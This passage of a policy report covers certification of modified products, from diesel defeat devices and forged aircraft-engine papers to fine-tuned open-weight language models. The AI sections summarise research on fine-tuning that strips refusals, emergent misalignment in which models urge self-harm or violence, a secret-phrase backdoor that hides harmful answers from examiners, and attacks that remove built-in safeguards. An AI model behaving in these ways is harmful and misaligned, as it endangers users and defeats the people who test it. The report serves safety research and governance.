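The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions* reports that many retailers advertised the devices openly online and often escaped penalties, partly because enforcement agencies had limited resources. Owners wanted more power, better mileage or a different look. Neither buyers nor sellers had reason to complain to the authorities, and the people who breathed the exhaust usually could not tell which truck it came from.

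In March 2020, EPA announced settlements with three sellers in Washington State and Idaho, whose products had caused at least 49 million pounds of excess emissions. It also named products that bypass emission controls, which it calls defeat devices, as one of its national enforcement priorities for 2020 to 2023.

Enforcement has since weakened. The agency left defeat devices off its list of priorities for 2024 to 2027 and returned them to its ordinary enforcement programme. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' on-board diagnostic systems. Tampering is still illegal and can lead to civil penalties. Sellers now face a lower risk of punishment, but the effect on the number of altered trucks is unknown without a newer estimate.

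The same could happen with software that controls driving. Once somebody has written a program that disables a safeguard, copying it costs almost nothing, and owners can install it themselves at home.

### Engine parts with forged papers

Aviation has strict rules on replacement parts, but a London parts trader called AOG Technics got around them from January 2019 to July 2023, selling over 60,000 engine parts for £6.9 million. *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, published by the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major fraud in Britain, reports that the company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, ran the scheme from his home office in Surrey. The SFO valued the fraud at £39.3 million.

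Most of the parts were for the CFM56, an engine common on Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. An aircraft part normally comes with a release certificate, in which an approved organisation confirms where the part came from and that it is fit to install. Zamora Yrala altered genuine certificates, wrote false memos and invented employees, according to LexisNexis' *SFO secures prison sentence for aircraft engine parts fraud*. Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* explains that thousands of the parts were second-hand and that their papers gave a false origin and status.

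The scheme began to collapse in mid-2023. Airline Routes & Ground Services, a trade magazine, credits an engineer at the Portuguese airline TAP with exposing it. Safran, one of the two companies that make the CFM56, then identified a certificate as fake. British, American and European authorities issued safety alerts, and airlines around the world grounded aircraft while they looked for the parts.

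Zamora Yrala pleaded guilty in December 2025 to fraudulent trading. Judge Simon Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison on 23 February 2026, and called his conduct a "more or less complete undermining" of the rules that protect passengers.

The case does not show how often the parts would have failed. Many may have been in good condition, but nobody could tell which. Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (2026) notes that the false records alone made the parts unairworthy. An airline that can't establish a part's history doesn't know how many flights the part has made, so it can't tell when to replace it.

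The AOG Technics fraud exposed a weakness in how buyers checked certificates. It is not evidence against Parts Manufacturer Approval, because AOG Technics was not an approved maker of third-party parts. Buyers could have confirmed the documents with the supposed issuer, but for parts worth around £115 many evidently didn't. The forgery was easy to prove once Safran had looked at a certificate. A public register of certificates, or a digital signature that only the issuer could produce, would have made the fraud much harder.

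### Reprocessed devices and approved aircraft parts

Reprocessed medical devices have a better record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the safety of reprocessed single-use devices in 2008. The FDA had received 434 reports of harm or malfunction between 2003 and 2006 that identified a reprocessed device. The FDA found that only 65 of these actually involved a reprocessed device that might have contributed to the event. The types of problems were the same as with new devices.

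GAO concluded that the available information did not indicate a higher risk to health from reprocessed devices. This is weaker than a finding that they are as safe as new ones, and GAO itself said the data did not allow a rigorous comparison. Hospitals do not report every malfunction, and staff may not realise that a reprocessed instrument contributed to an infection. GAO also did not know how often doctors had used reprocessed and new devices, so it could not compare failure rates. The review does suggest that reprocessing was not causing some large and obvious new kind of harm.

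Public evidence on approved third-party aircraft parts is thinner. The failure reports that makers send to the FAA do not include how many parts are in service or how long they have flown, so nobody outside the industry can calculate whether approved copies fail more or less often than originals. Airlines have used approved copies for decades, which makes a very high failure rate unlikely. But airlines choose which parts to buy from third parties, and may prefer to buy the most critical ones from the engine's maker.

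Approval does not prevent every defect. In 2016 the FAA ordered the gradual removal of certain cylinders that ECi had made for Continental piston engines, because the cylinder head could separate from the barrel. The cylinders had Parts Manufacturer Approval. But the FAA knew who had made them and which engines they fitted, and owners could check the serial numbers.

### Who wants the rule to work?

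All these industries had rules, but the record was worst where customers wanted to break them. Hospitals want reprocessed catheters to be sterile, airlines want their engines to keep running, and both have staff who can examine what they buy. The owners of deleted pickups paid someone to remove the emissions controls, and most of the harm fell on other people.

Traceability also matters. A reprocessor puts its name on each product and risks its business if it does careless work. The airlines that bought from AOG Technics wanted genuine parts as much as hospitals want clean catheters, but that did not help until someone checked the documents with the company that had supposedly issued them.

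These are only a few cases, and the industries differ in other ways. Aviation and medical regulators deal with a limited number of professional buyers, while the owners of diesel pickups are scattered across the country. This could explain part of the difference even if all the buyers had the same motives.

openpilot's users have mixed motives. Nearly all of them want the car to stop for an obstacle, so they should welcome a fork that brakes better, and would probably tell its maintainer if it braked worse. Some find the driver monitoring annoying and would be glad to be rid of it. comma.ai's ban on weakening the monitoring is therefore more like the rules on diesel exhaust, and a regulator should not expect users to report the forks that break it.

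## Experiments on the safety of modified open-weight models

There is little field data on modified open-weight models, because people who download a model don't have to report what they do with it. Researchers can instead modify a model themselves and give it the same safety test before and after. In most published experiments the two results differ, and the original model's score is a poor predictor of how much. This suggests that a certificate for the original is not good evidence that modified copies are safe.

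The number of altered copies is large and uncertain. In April 2025 Alibaba said that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family on the hosting site Hugging Face. That total probably includes copies that were only compressed. Researchers can examine very few of them closely. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested 14 small text models, chosen from a census of such models on Hugging Face after a review of the documentation of the most promising. The selection favoured well-documented models, so the sample may not represent the rest.

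### Refusals after harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether models still refuse after fine-tuning on harmless data. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

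| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

(GPT-3.5 Turbo has two starting scores because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

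Llama 2 had an almost perfect safety score before it was modified, but afterward it was much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Requests about malware, fraud and economic harm got through more often than others, so an average over all categories could hide a serious failure in one.

Mixing examples of proper refusals into the training data helped only partly. With 250 such examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after training on Alpaca was 21.8 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent without them. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1 per cent, still four times the rate before training.

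Both models are long out of date, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 newer open-weight models and found that harmless fine-tuning still made them more likely to help with harmful requests, with little loss of general ability.

Even if an examiner tests the modified copy itself, a dishonest modifier could make it look fairly safe by training it to give harmful answers mainly when a question contains a secret phrase the examiner doesn't know. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2 per cent of their test questions, but to 63.3 per cent when the same questions ended with a secret phrase.

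### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals matter when somebody asks for something harmful, but fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect, which they called "emergent misalignment", in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. After they fine-tuned it on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

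*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the data presented as teaching material. A reviewer who checked a dataset only for flawed code therefore could not predict how the model would behave.

The reported rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). The most affected open-weight model, Qwen-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*).

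Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, where the effect reappeared, and on 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

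Each open-weight model was trained twice, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Three models became misaligned in one of the two runs, and the other seven never did. For those three, a safety test of one copy would have given the wrong answer about the other, even though both were made from the same model with the same data.

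Training on bad advice seems to misalign models more than training on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of unrelated questions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates of 17 to 35 per cent after training on harmful data, while good data in the same subjects rarely caused misalignment. But Rao, Gong and colleagues warn in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) that superficial features of the data affect the result. In their experiments, a little good data seemed to realign a misaligned model quickly, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

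### Which models are vulnerable?

The largest comparison so far comes from Domingues and colleagues, who trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

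If a model deceived people in 20 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and 60 per cent after, the result would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, meaning that the share of cases in which it did not deceive people had halved, from 80 to 40 per cent. The average over all behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and vulnerability, which seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that larger models were more vulnerable. Both could be right, because Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights, and the largest model in the study by Domingues and colleagues has 70 billion.

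The result for Qwen3.8-27B is encouraging, but it may not mean the model is robust. Domingues and colleagues used a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and in this model the add-on reached fewer parts of the network than usual. Another fine-tuning method might have more effect. They also trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results depended on the random seed.

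Their data show that a short test can miss changes in behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on Betley's eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the scale above. Among pairs of modified models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Asking more questions of the same kind would not entirely solve this. By the rule of three, a model with no failures on 330 questions could still fail on nearly 1 per cent of similar ones, and the rule does not apply to behaviours that the questions leave out.

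The original model contains some information about how it will behave after modification. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of unmodified models as they processed the test questions, and could partly predict from it which questions the models would answer badly after fine-tuning. Ordinary safety scores are less helpful for prediction. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, perhaps only because they had more to lose.

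### Small changes with large effects

Within a single experiment, bigger changes to a model usually do more harm to its safety. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) trained the 4-billion-weight model Gemma 3 on harmful data with add-ons of different sizes, and found that misalignment rose steadily with add-on size.

Across experiments, the amount of training data is a poor predictor of how much a modification affects safety. Ten harmful examples were enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, while 13 whole datasets barely affected Qwen3.8-27B. The effect can also depend on when training stops. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and showed no significant misalignment, but it was badly misaligned by the end.

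The clearest evidence comes from GPT-4o, which Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned again with each adjustment scaled down to 3 per cent of the default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. Smaller adjustments take as much computing as larger ones, so a legal test based on computing power, such as the European Commission's one-third threshold, would treat the two versions alike.

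### Medical models

Most of these experiments use data that no responsible company would choose. Developers who adapt a model for medicine normally use reliable medical data, and experiments with that kind of data have had more mixed results.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk questions about subjects such as overdoses and drug interactions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of them. UltraMedical, a medical model built on Llama 3.1 8B, gave unsafe answers to 61.2 per cent. Another medical version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to only 4.8 per cent, so the word "medical" in a model's name is a poor guide to its safety.

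*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room and received 270 harmful commands, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. Seven of the medical models were safer than their counterparts, and the average difference was small enough to be due to chance.

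In this test the UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already so safe on the medical questions that it could hardly improve, whereas on the robot test every Llama model broke medical ethics in response to more than 60 per cent of the commands. The two tests also measure different things, so a model could learn to protect patients from a robot and still explain too much about poisons.

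Other studies suggest that medical training can change the kind of risk. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found no overall change in risk across three pairs of models. In two of the pairs, the medical version gave less risky advice about doses but was more overconfident. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese medical conversations, medical fine-tuning cut the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50, and the drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter version.

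*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also compared Qwen3-8B with a medical version, which did worse on every safety measure. However, some samples were small. For example, the medical version made biased judgements in 13 of 40 comparisons of patients and the original in 6 of 40, a gap that could be due to chance.

AI models grade most of these answers, which adds some error. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), clinicians checked a sample and agreed with the AI's rating of safe or unsafe 88.8 per cent of the time. Errors on that scale could hide a change of a few percentage points, but they can't explain a jump from 1.6 to 61.2 per cent.

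### From refusals to physical safety

A chatbot's refusal of harmful requests is a weak measure of whether a machine will behave safely. A driving model can refuse every malicious request and still fail to notice a stopped lorry. Even Nakao and Takemoto judged only the robot's plans and assumed that its arms and wheels would carry them out correctly.

Tests of driving models before and after fine-tuning seem scarce. Gulati and Raval give one reason to expect that text-only tests would be inadequate. Their most heavily modified model scored 41 for misalignment on text-only tests and 71 on tests that included images.

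Research on power grids comes closer to measuring physical safety, because engineers can calculate whether a proposed action would overload a line. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuned models produced better-formatted and more accurate answers, but their solutions still satisfied only about 55 to 60 per cent of the physical constraints, roughly the same as before fine-tuning. Users might well trust the answers more because they are better formatted.

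*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) had much better results. Its model chooses which power lines to disconnect during a safety shutdown. The researchers trained it on solutions from a conventional optimisation program and limited it to a strict format that other software can check. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the number of physically impossible proposals on a simulated grid. Unlike training on general medical text, this training had a clear physical target.

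### Fine-tuning that keeps a model safe

Developers can avoid much of the loss if they check for it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they could have stopped earlier with an aligned model that had learned at least 90 per cent of the task. This did not work for models trained on reckless medical advice, which is hardly surprising because giving such advice was itself the task. All 12 became misaligned, and stopping early enough to prevent that always left more than a tenth of the task unlearned.

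Other methods change the training. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes one that checks each training step against a separate set of safety examples and corrects any step that would weaken safety too much. In tests on three models and three tasks, with harmful examples in the training data, it had the lowest or close to the lowest harm of any method in nearly every case. It slightly reduced accuracy and roughly doubled the time per step. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions weakened the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while its method kept them strong.

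All these methods need a developer who wants the model to stay safe. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents tools for measuring and repairing lost safety, argues that whoever did the fine-tuning is best placed to use them. It leaves open whether a repair would survive another round of fine-tuning, which matters because the next person to download the repaired model may well retrain it.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

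The original developer could instead try to build in safety that later training cannot easily remove. Most attempts have failed. Hossain and colleagues tried to remove the safeguards of their 21 models, five of which had special defences. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and convincing help), and counted only attacks after which the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general-knowledge test. For every model, at least one of these attacks raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

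According to Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, but outside testers have found that the best last only several hundred.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data from which they had filtered documents related to biological threats, to keep the models from learning dangerous knowledge. The stricter filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase, with no visible loss of other abilities. The models trained on the filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

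| Safeguard | Further training it withstood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier safeguards added after the main training | A few dozen to several hundred steps | Further training soon removes them |
| Booster, a defence tested on Qwen3-8B | At most 64 steps on mostly harmless data | Failed against stronger attacks |
| TAR, a defence tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reduced the worst harm score by only 0.12 | General-knowledge score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 |
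| Filtering the training data | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | The model can use dangerous information that a user supplies |

Filtering is clearly the strongest of these defences, but the 300 million tokens used to test it were only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion in the original training, and a determined group could use more. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering, so their study provides no check on that figure. O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of their defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with information.

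Filtering works on information that a model can do without. A medical model needs information about which doses are dangerous, and a driving model needs information about how to accelerate. Removing that information could not make either model safe, because the same facts are useful or harmful depending on how the model applies them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it assumed that people would remove the safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous the result could be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company trained private versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It used its own best methods and imagined an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

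One modified version of gpt-oss refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities. Refusals therefore offered no protection, so the decision to release had to depend on what the model could do without them. The strongest modified versions did worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were private. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. However, on four biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average.

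The researchers also compared the modified gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and concluded that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available. They did not give those models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified versions had not reached the High level.

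A test like this can support a conclusion about many modified copies of a model. If OpenAI's specialists could not push the model past the danger threshold, a less capable modifier with the same tools probably couldn't either. But the conclusion depends on the methods of 2025, and people can apply better ones to the same weights years later. The test also covers only two kinds of deliberate misuse, so a hospital that fine-tuned gpt-oss to advise patients would learn nothing from it about whether the advice was safe.

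## Which certification methods carry over to open-weight models

Two invented cases show how far each certification method carries over to a modified model. In the first, a hospital downloads an open-weight language model and fine-tunes it on past prescriptions for adults. The model reads each new prescription alongside the patient's notes and flags doses that look wrong, and a pharmacist makes the decision. In the second, someone using a pseudonym fine-tunes the same model to be "more helpful" at everything and uploads it to a hosting site with a two-line description.

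### Fingerprints and signatures

A certificate has to identify the item it covers, and a checksum identifies a file of weights. SHA-256, a common kind of checksum, gives a 256-bit number called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

A digital signature also identifies who vouches for the file. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for an open-source signing tool, describes signing a list of the model's files and their hashes. A user's computer checks the signature, then recalculates the hashes from the files it received and compares them with the list. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first full release in April 2025. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start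 Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking signatures when a server loads a model is still a manual step.

The developer's signature often doesn't cover the file people run, because many users download a compressed (quantized) copy that somebody else made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get an identical file. None included enough detail about the process to make this possible.

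Two people can compress the same weights honestly and still get different files. The compression program searches for the scale that best fits each small block of weights. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which changes the rounding and can make the search choose a different scale. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files and could reproduce only one from the published details. After they added the missing compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, seven of the eight matched on x86 processors, the type in most PCs.

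Whoever compressed the model could sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest person can also validly sign a sabotaged copy. The hospital can avoid the problem by compressing its own model and testing the exact file it will run. The uploader can also sign, but a signature under a pseudonym shows only that two files came from the same unknown person. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's "verified" badges confirm an organisation's identity but are not a security audit.

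### The host becomes a system and a task

Aviation regulators approve a modification for use with a listed aircraft. For a language model, the equivalent of the aircraft is everything around the weights: the standing instructions, the databases and tools it can use, the settings that control how randomly it picks words, and the task. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a running system may combine several models, fine-tuned add-ons and prompt templates, so checking only the base model's hash is not enough.

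The hospital can list all of this. Its certificate would name the model's weights, the instructions, the version of the drug database, the record system that supplies patients' body weights and test results, and the adult wards where pharmacists use the checker. Extending the checker to the children's ward would mean a new host, because safe doses for children are different and the hospital trained the model on data from adults.

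The uploader can't name a host because each person who downloads the variant supplies a different one. An authority could still approve a system that someone later builds with the variant, but that person would have to apply.

### Proof by identity and proof by test

Proof by identity works for exact copies. If a hospital installs the tested file on a second server, matching hashes show that the model is the same. The method fails once anyone changes the weights, because fine-tuning is meant to make the model behave differently. Training a small add-on and leaving the original weights intact doesn't help, because every answer depends on both.

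The hospital therefore needs a test with a pass mark, and it can write one because the task is narrow. Suppose its doctors write 2,000 prescriptions a day and 1 in 100 has a wrong dose. The checker catches 95 per cent of the wrong doses and flags 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Wrong doses | Correct doses |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags | 19 | 99 |
| Checker clears | 1 | 1,881 |

Pharmacists would see 118 alerts a day, only 19 of them real, and might start to dismiss alerts without reading them. The pass mark therefore has to limit false alarms as well as misses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the checker misses fewer than about 1 in 100 wrong doses, the hospital would need it to catch 300 wrong doses in a row, by the rule of three. It would need another 300 for each patient group that requires the same assurance, such as people with failing kidneys.

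There is no pass mark for general helpfulness. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Developers tend to compare a new model with those already available. Before Thinking Machines released its open-weight Inkling models, it fine-tuned versions of them to comply with harmful requests, according to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The altered versions were about as capable as existing open-weight models at dangerous tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

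Replacement brake pads have to match a fixed reference, whereas each new open-weight model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If each release carried 5 per cent more risk than the one before, the risk would double after about 14 releases, even though every comparison looked acceptable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns about this kind of accumulation and recommends periodic reviews of the overall trend.

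### Limits on doses and limits on text

openpilot's safety limiter works because steering and braking commands are numbers with fixed bounds. The hospital can put part of its problem into that form. An ordinary program can look up the maximum dose for a drug and hold any prescription above it, whatever the model concluded. For a drug with a limit of 15 mg per kilogram and a patient who weighs 60 kg, the maximum is 900 mg, so the program would stop a mistyped dose of 9,000 mg.

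The limiter sets the right maximum only if its inputs are correct. If a nurse entered the same patient's weight in pounds, as 132, the maximum would rise to 1,980 mg, more than twice the correct limit. The limiter also can't do what the hospital wanted a language model for, such as noticing in the notes that a patient's kidneys are failing and that the usual dose is now too high.

Engineers have recommended this division of labour since at least 2017. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended that the car industry's functional-safety standard allow machine learning only in individual components, because conventional safety techniques have little to work on when a single network does everything. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) compared five ways to fit machine learning into such standards and credited only one, a safety monitor, with assurance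 for the whole system.

Open-ended text has no comparable bounds. A sentence about a poison can be a warning or an instruction, and no simple program can reliably distinguish the two. Some developers add a guard model that screens requests and answers, but the guard model must also be tested for errors, and whoever uploads a modified version can leave it out.

### Approving changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan, like those for medical devices, needs bounds that predict how the changed version will behave. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that none of the obvious bounds for a language model is reliable, whether on the amount of training data, its subject or the computing power used.

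The hospital could set bounds on results instead. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on new prescriptions, provided each version passes the same test. However, repeated attempts weaken the test. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the hospital tries 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent,

assuming that their results are independent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test cases.

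The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends re-testing the affected components after a material change to the training data, training methods, model architecture, tools or form of release. These are good triggers, but it is hard to know which behaviours a change to the weights has affected, so the hospital would be safer repeating the whole test, which is practical for one narrow task.

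Thinking Machines keeps some control over other people's changes through Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models on the company's servers. This makes customers depend on the company, though many of them chose open weights to avoid that. Someone who uploads a modified model has no such supervisor and hasn't agreed to any plan.

### Recalling a model

If the checker turns out to miss a certain kind of overdose, the hospital can switch it off the same day. The hospital knows every user, and if it has kept records, pharmacists can review the prescriptions the checker cleared.

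Faults in the base model are harder to handle. Its developer doesn't have a list of hospitals to warn, and a corrected version helps only those that adopt it. A hospital that switches would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the corrected model, because it trained its changes into the old weights.

The uploader can delete a model's original page but not the copies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how a deepfake community coordinated to archive more than 5,000 models and re-upload them to Hugging Face. Some remained available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Researchers are developing ways to infer a variant's base model and to put hidden marks in weights, which could help a site find copies. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that people can defeat both methods with some effort.

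### Safety elements out of context

The car standard ISO 26262 has a procedure for safety-related components whose maker doesn't know which car or system they will go into. For example, a chip company may sell the same microcontroller for steering systems and electric windows. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* calls such a component a "safety element out of context".

The maker assesses the component against assumed conditions. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists the documents that come with the component. They cover the assumptions about how and where the customer will use it, its safety requirements and possible failures, and the evidence that it meets those requirements under the assumptions. A safety manual gives the integrator, the company that builds the component into a vehicle, instructions for installing, configuring and testing it.

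The integrator must then verify that every assumption is true of the actual vehicle. Suppose the chip company assumed that a separate circuit would cut power to the steering motor within 10 milliseconds if the chip stopped responding, but the integrator's circuit takes 50. According to Embitel, an engineering company, the integrator analyses the effect of the difference and may accept it if the safety goals still hold; otherwise, someone must change the vehicle's system, its safety concept or the component.

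An open-weight developer could similarly assess a model on the assumptions that users write in English, that a qualified person reviews every answer and that nobody changes the weights. A hospital that used the model unmodified could check that these assumptions hold and then rely on much of the developer's evidence. The hospital in the example broke the last assumption by fine-tuning the model. Like a steering company that has rewired the inside of the chip, it needs new evidence for the altered component as well as for how it uses that component.

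Proposals from 2025 or 2026 that apply this concept by name to modified models are hard to find. The closest is probably *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes a "Safety Card" that stays with a model as people modify it, much like a safety manual that every integrator updates. Each modifier would re-evaluate safety after any fine-tuning, add their changes to the model's recorded history, and mark which earlier statements still hold and which need new tests.

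The card depends on modifiers being willing to do the work, and current habits are not encouraging. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million descriptions, a million discussions and 73 million change records on Hugging Face and found only about 1,500 that mentioned the EU's AI Act. Statements about compliance mostly addressed who was responsible for it and rarely how anyone had achieved it.

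### Safety cases for modified models

A safety case, the kind of argument the SELF DRIVE Act would require for automated driving, starts with one broad claim about a system's risk in a stated use, then divides that claim into ones narrow enough to test. The hospital's broad claim might be that patients receive fewer harmful doses with the checker than without it.

| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
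| Pharmacists are using the system that the hospital tested | Hashes of the weights, instructions and drug database |
| The checker misses few wrong doses and raises few false alarms | Test on prescriptions with known errors |
| A gross overdose cannot pass if the model fails | Tests of the dose limiter |
| Pharmacists remain alert | Trial with deliberately planted errors |
| Somebody will notice and correct faults | Records, a reporting procedure and a named person who can switch the system off |

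The claim about pharmacists shows why testing the model alone is not enough. Suppose pharmacists alone miss 10 per cent of wrong doses and the checker misses 20 per cent. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent. But if pharmacists come to trust the checker so much that they miss 60 per cent, the combined figure is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent, which is worse than the 10 per cent missed without a checker. In practice, the same prescriptions would probably be hard for both, so the combined figure could be higher still.

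Someone outside the project should review the argument, because a hospital that has paid for a checker will be tempted to interpret the evidence too favorably. A safety case also makes it easier to see which claims a change affects. Moving to a new server affects the claim about hashes, while retraining means rechecking the claim about errors and perhaps the one about pharmacists.

Published work on safety cases for AI mostly concerns the original developer. O'Brien and colleagues mention several strategies, including arguments that controls around the model will contain it, that its safeguards will hold, or that it lacks a dangerous ability. The first two can't be relied on for an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it decides which controls to keep and can remove the safeguards by retraining it. The third can still apply to copies the developer never sees, provided the model resists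 attempts to train the dangerous ability into it.

O'Brien and colleagues treat tamper resistance as evidence for such arguments. A careful developer might therefore claim that no one with a given budget and today's methods could modify the model to give it a specific dangerous ability. This claim would cover the uploader's variant, but only for that ability and only while the assumed budget and methods remain realistic.

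### Who should have to prove safety?

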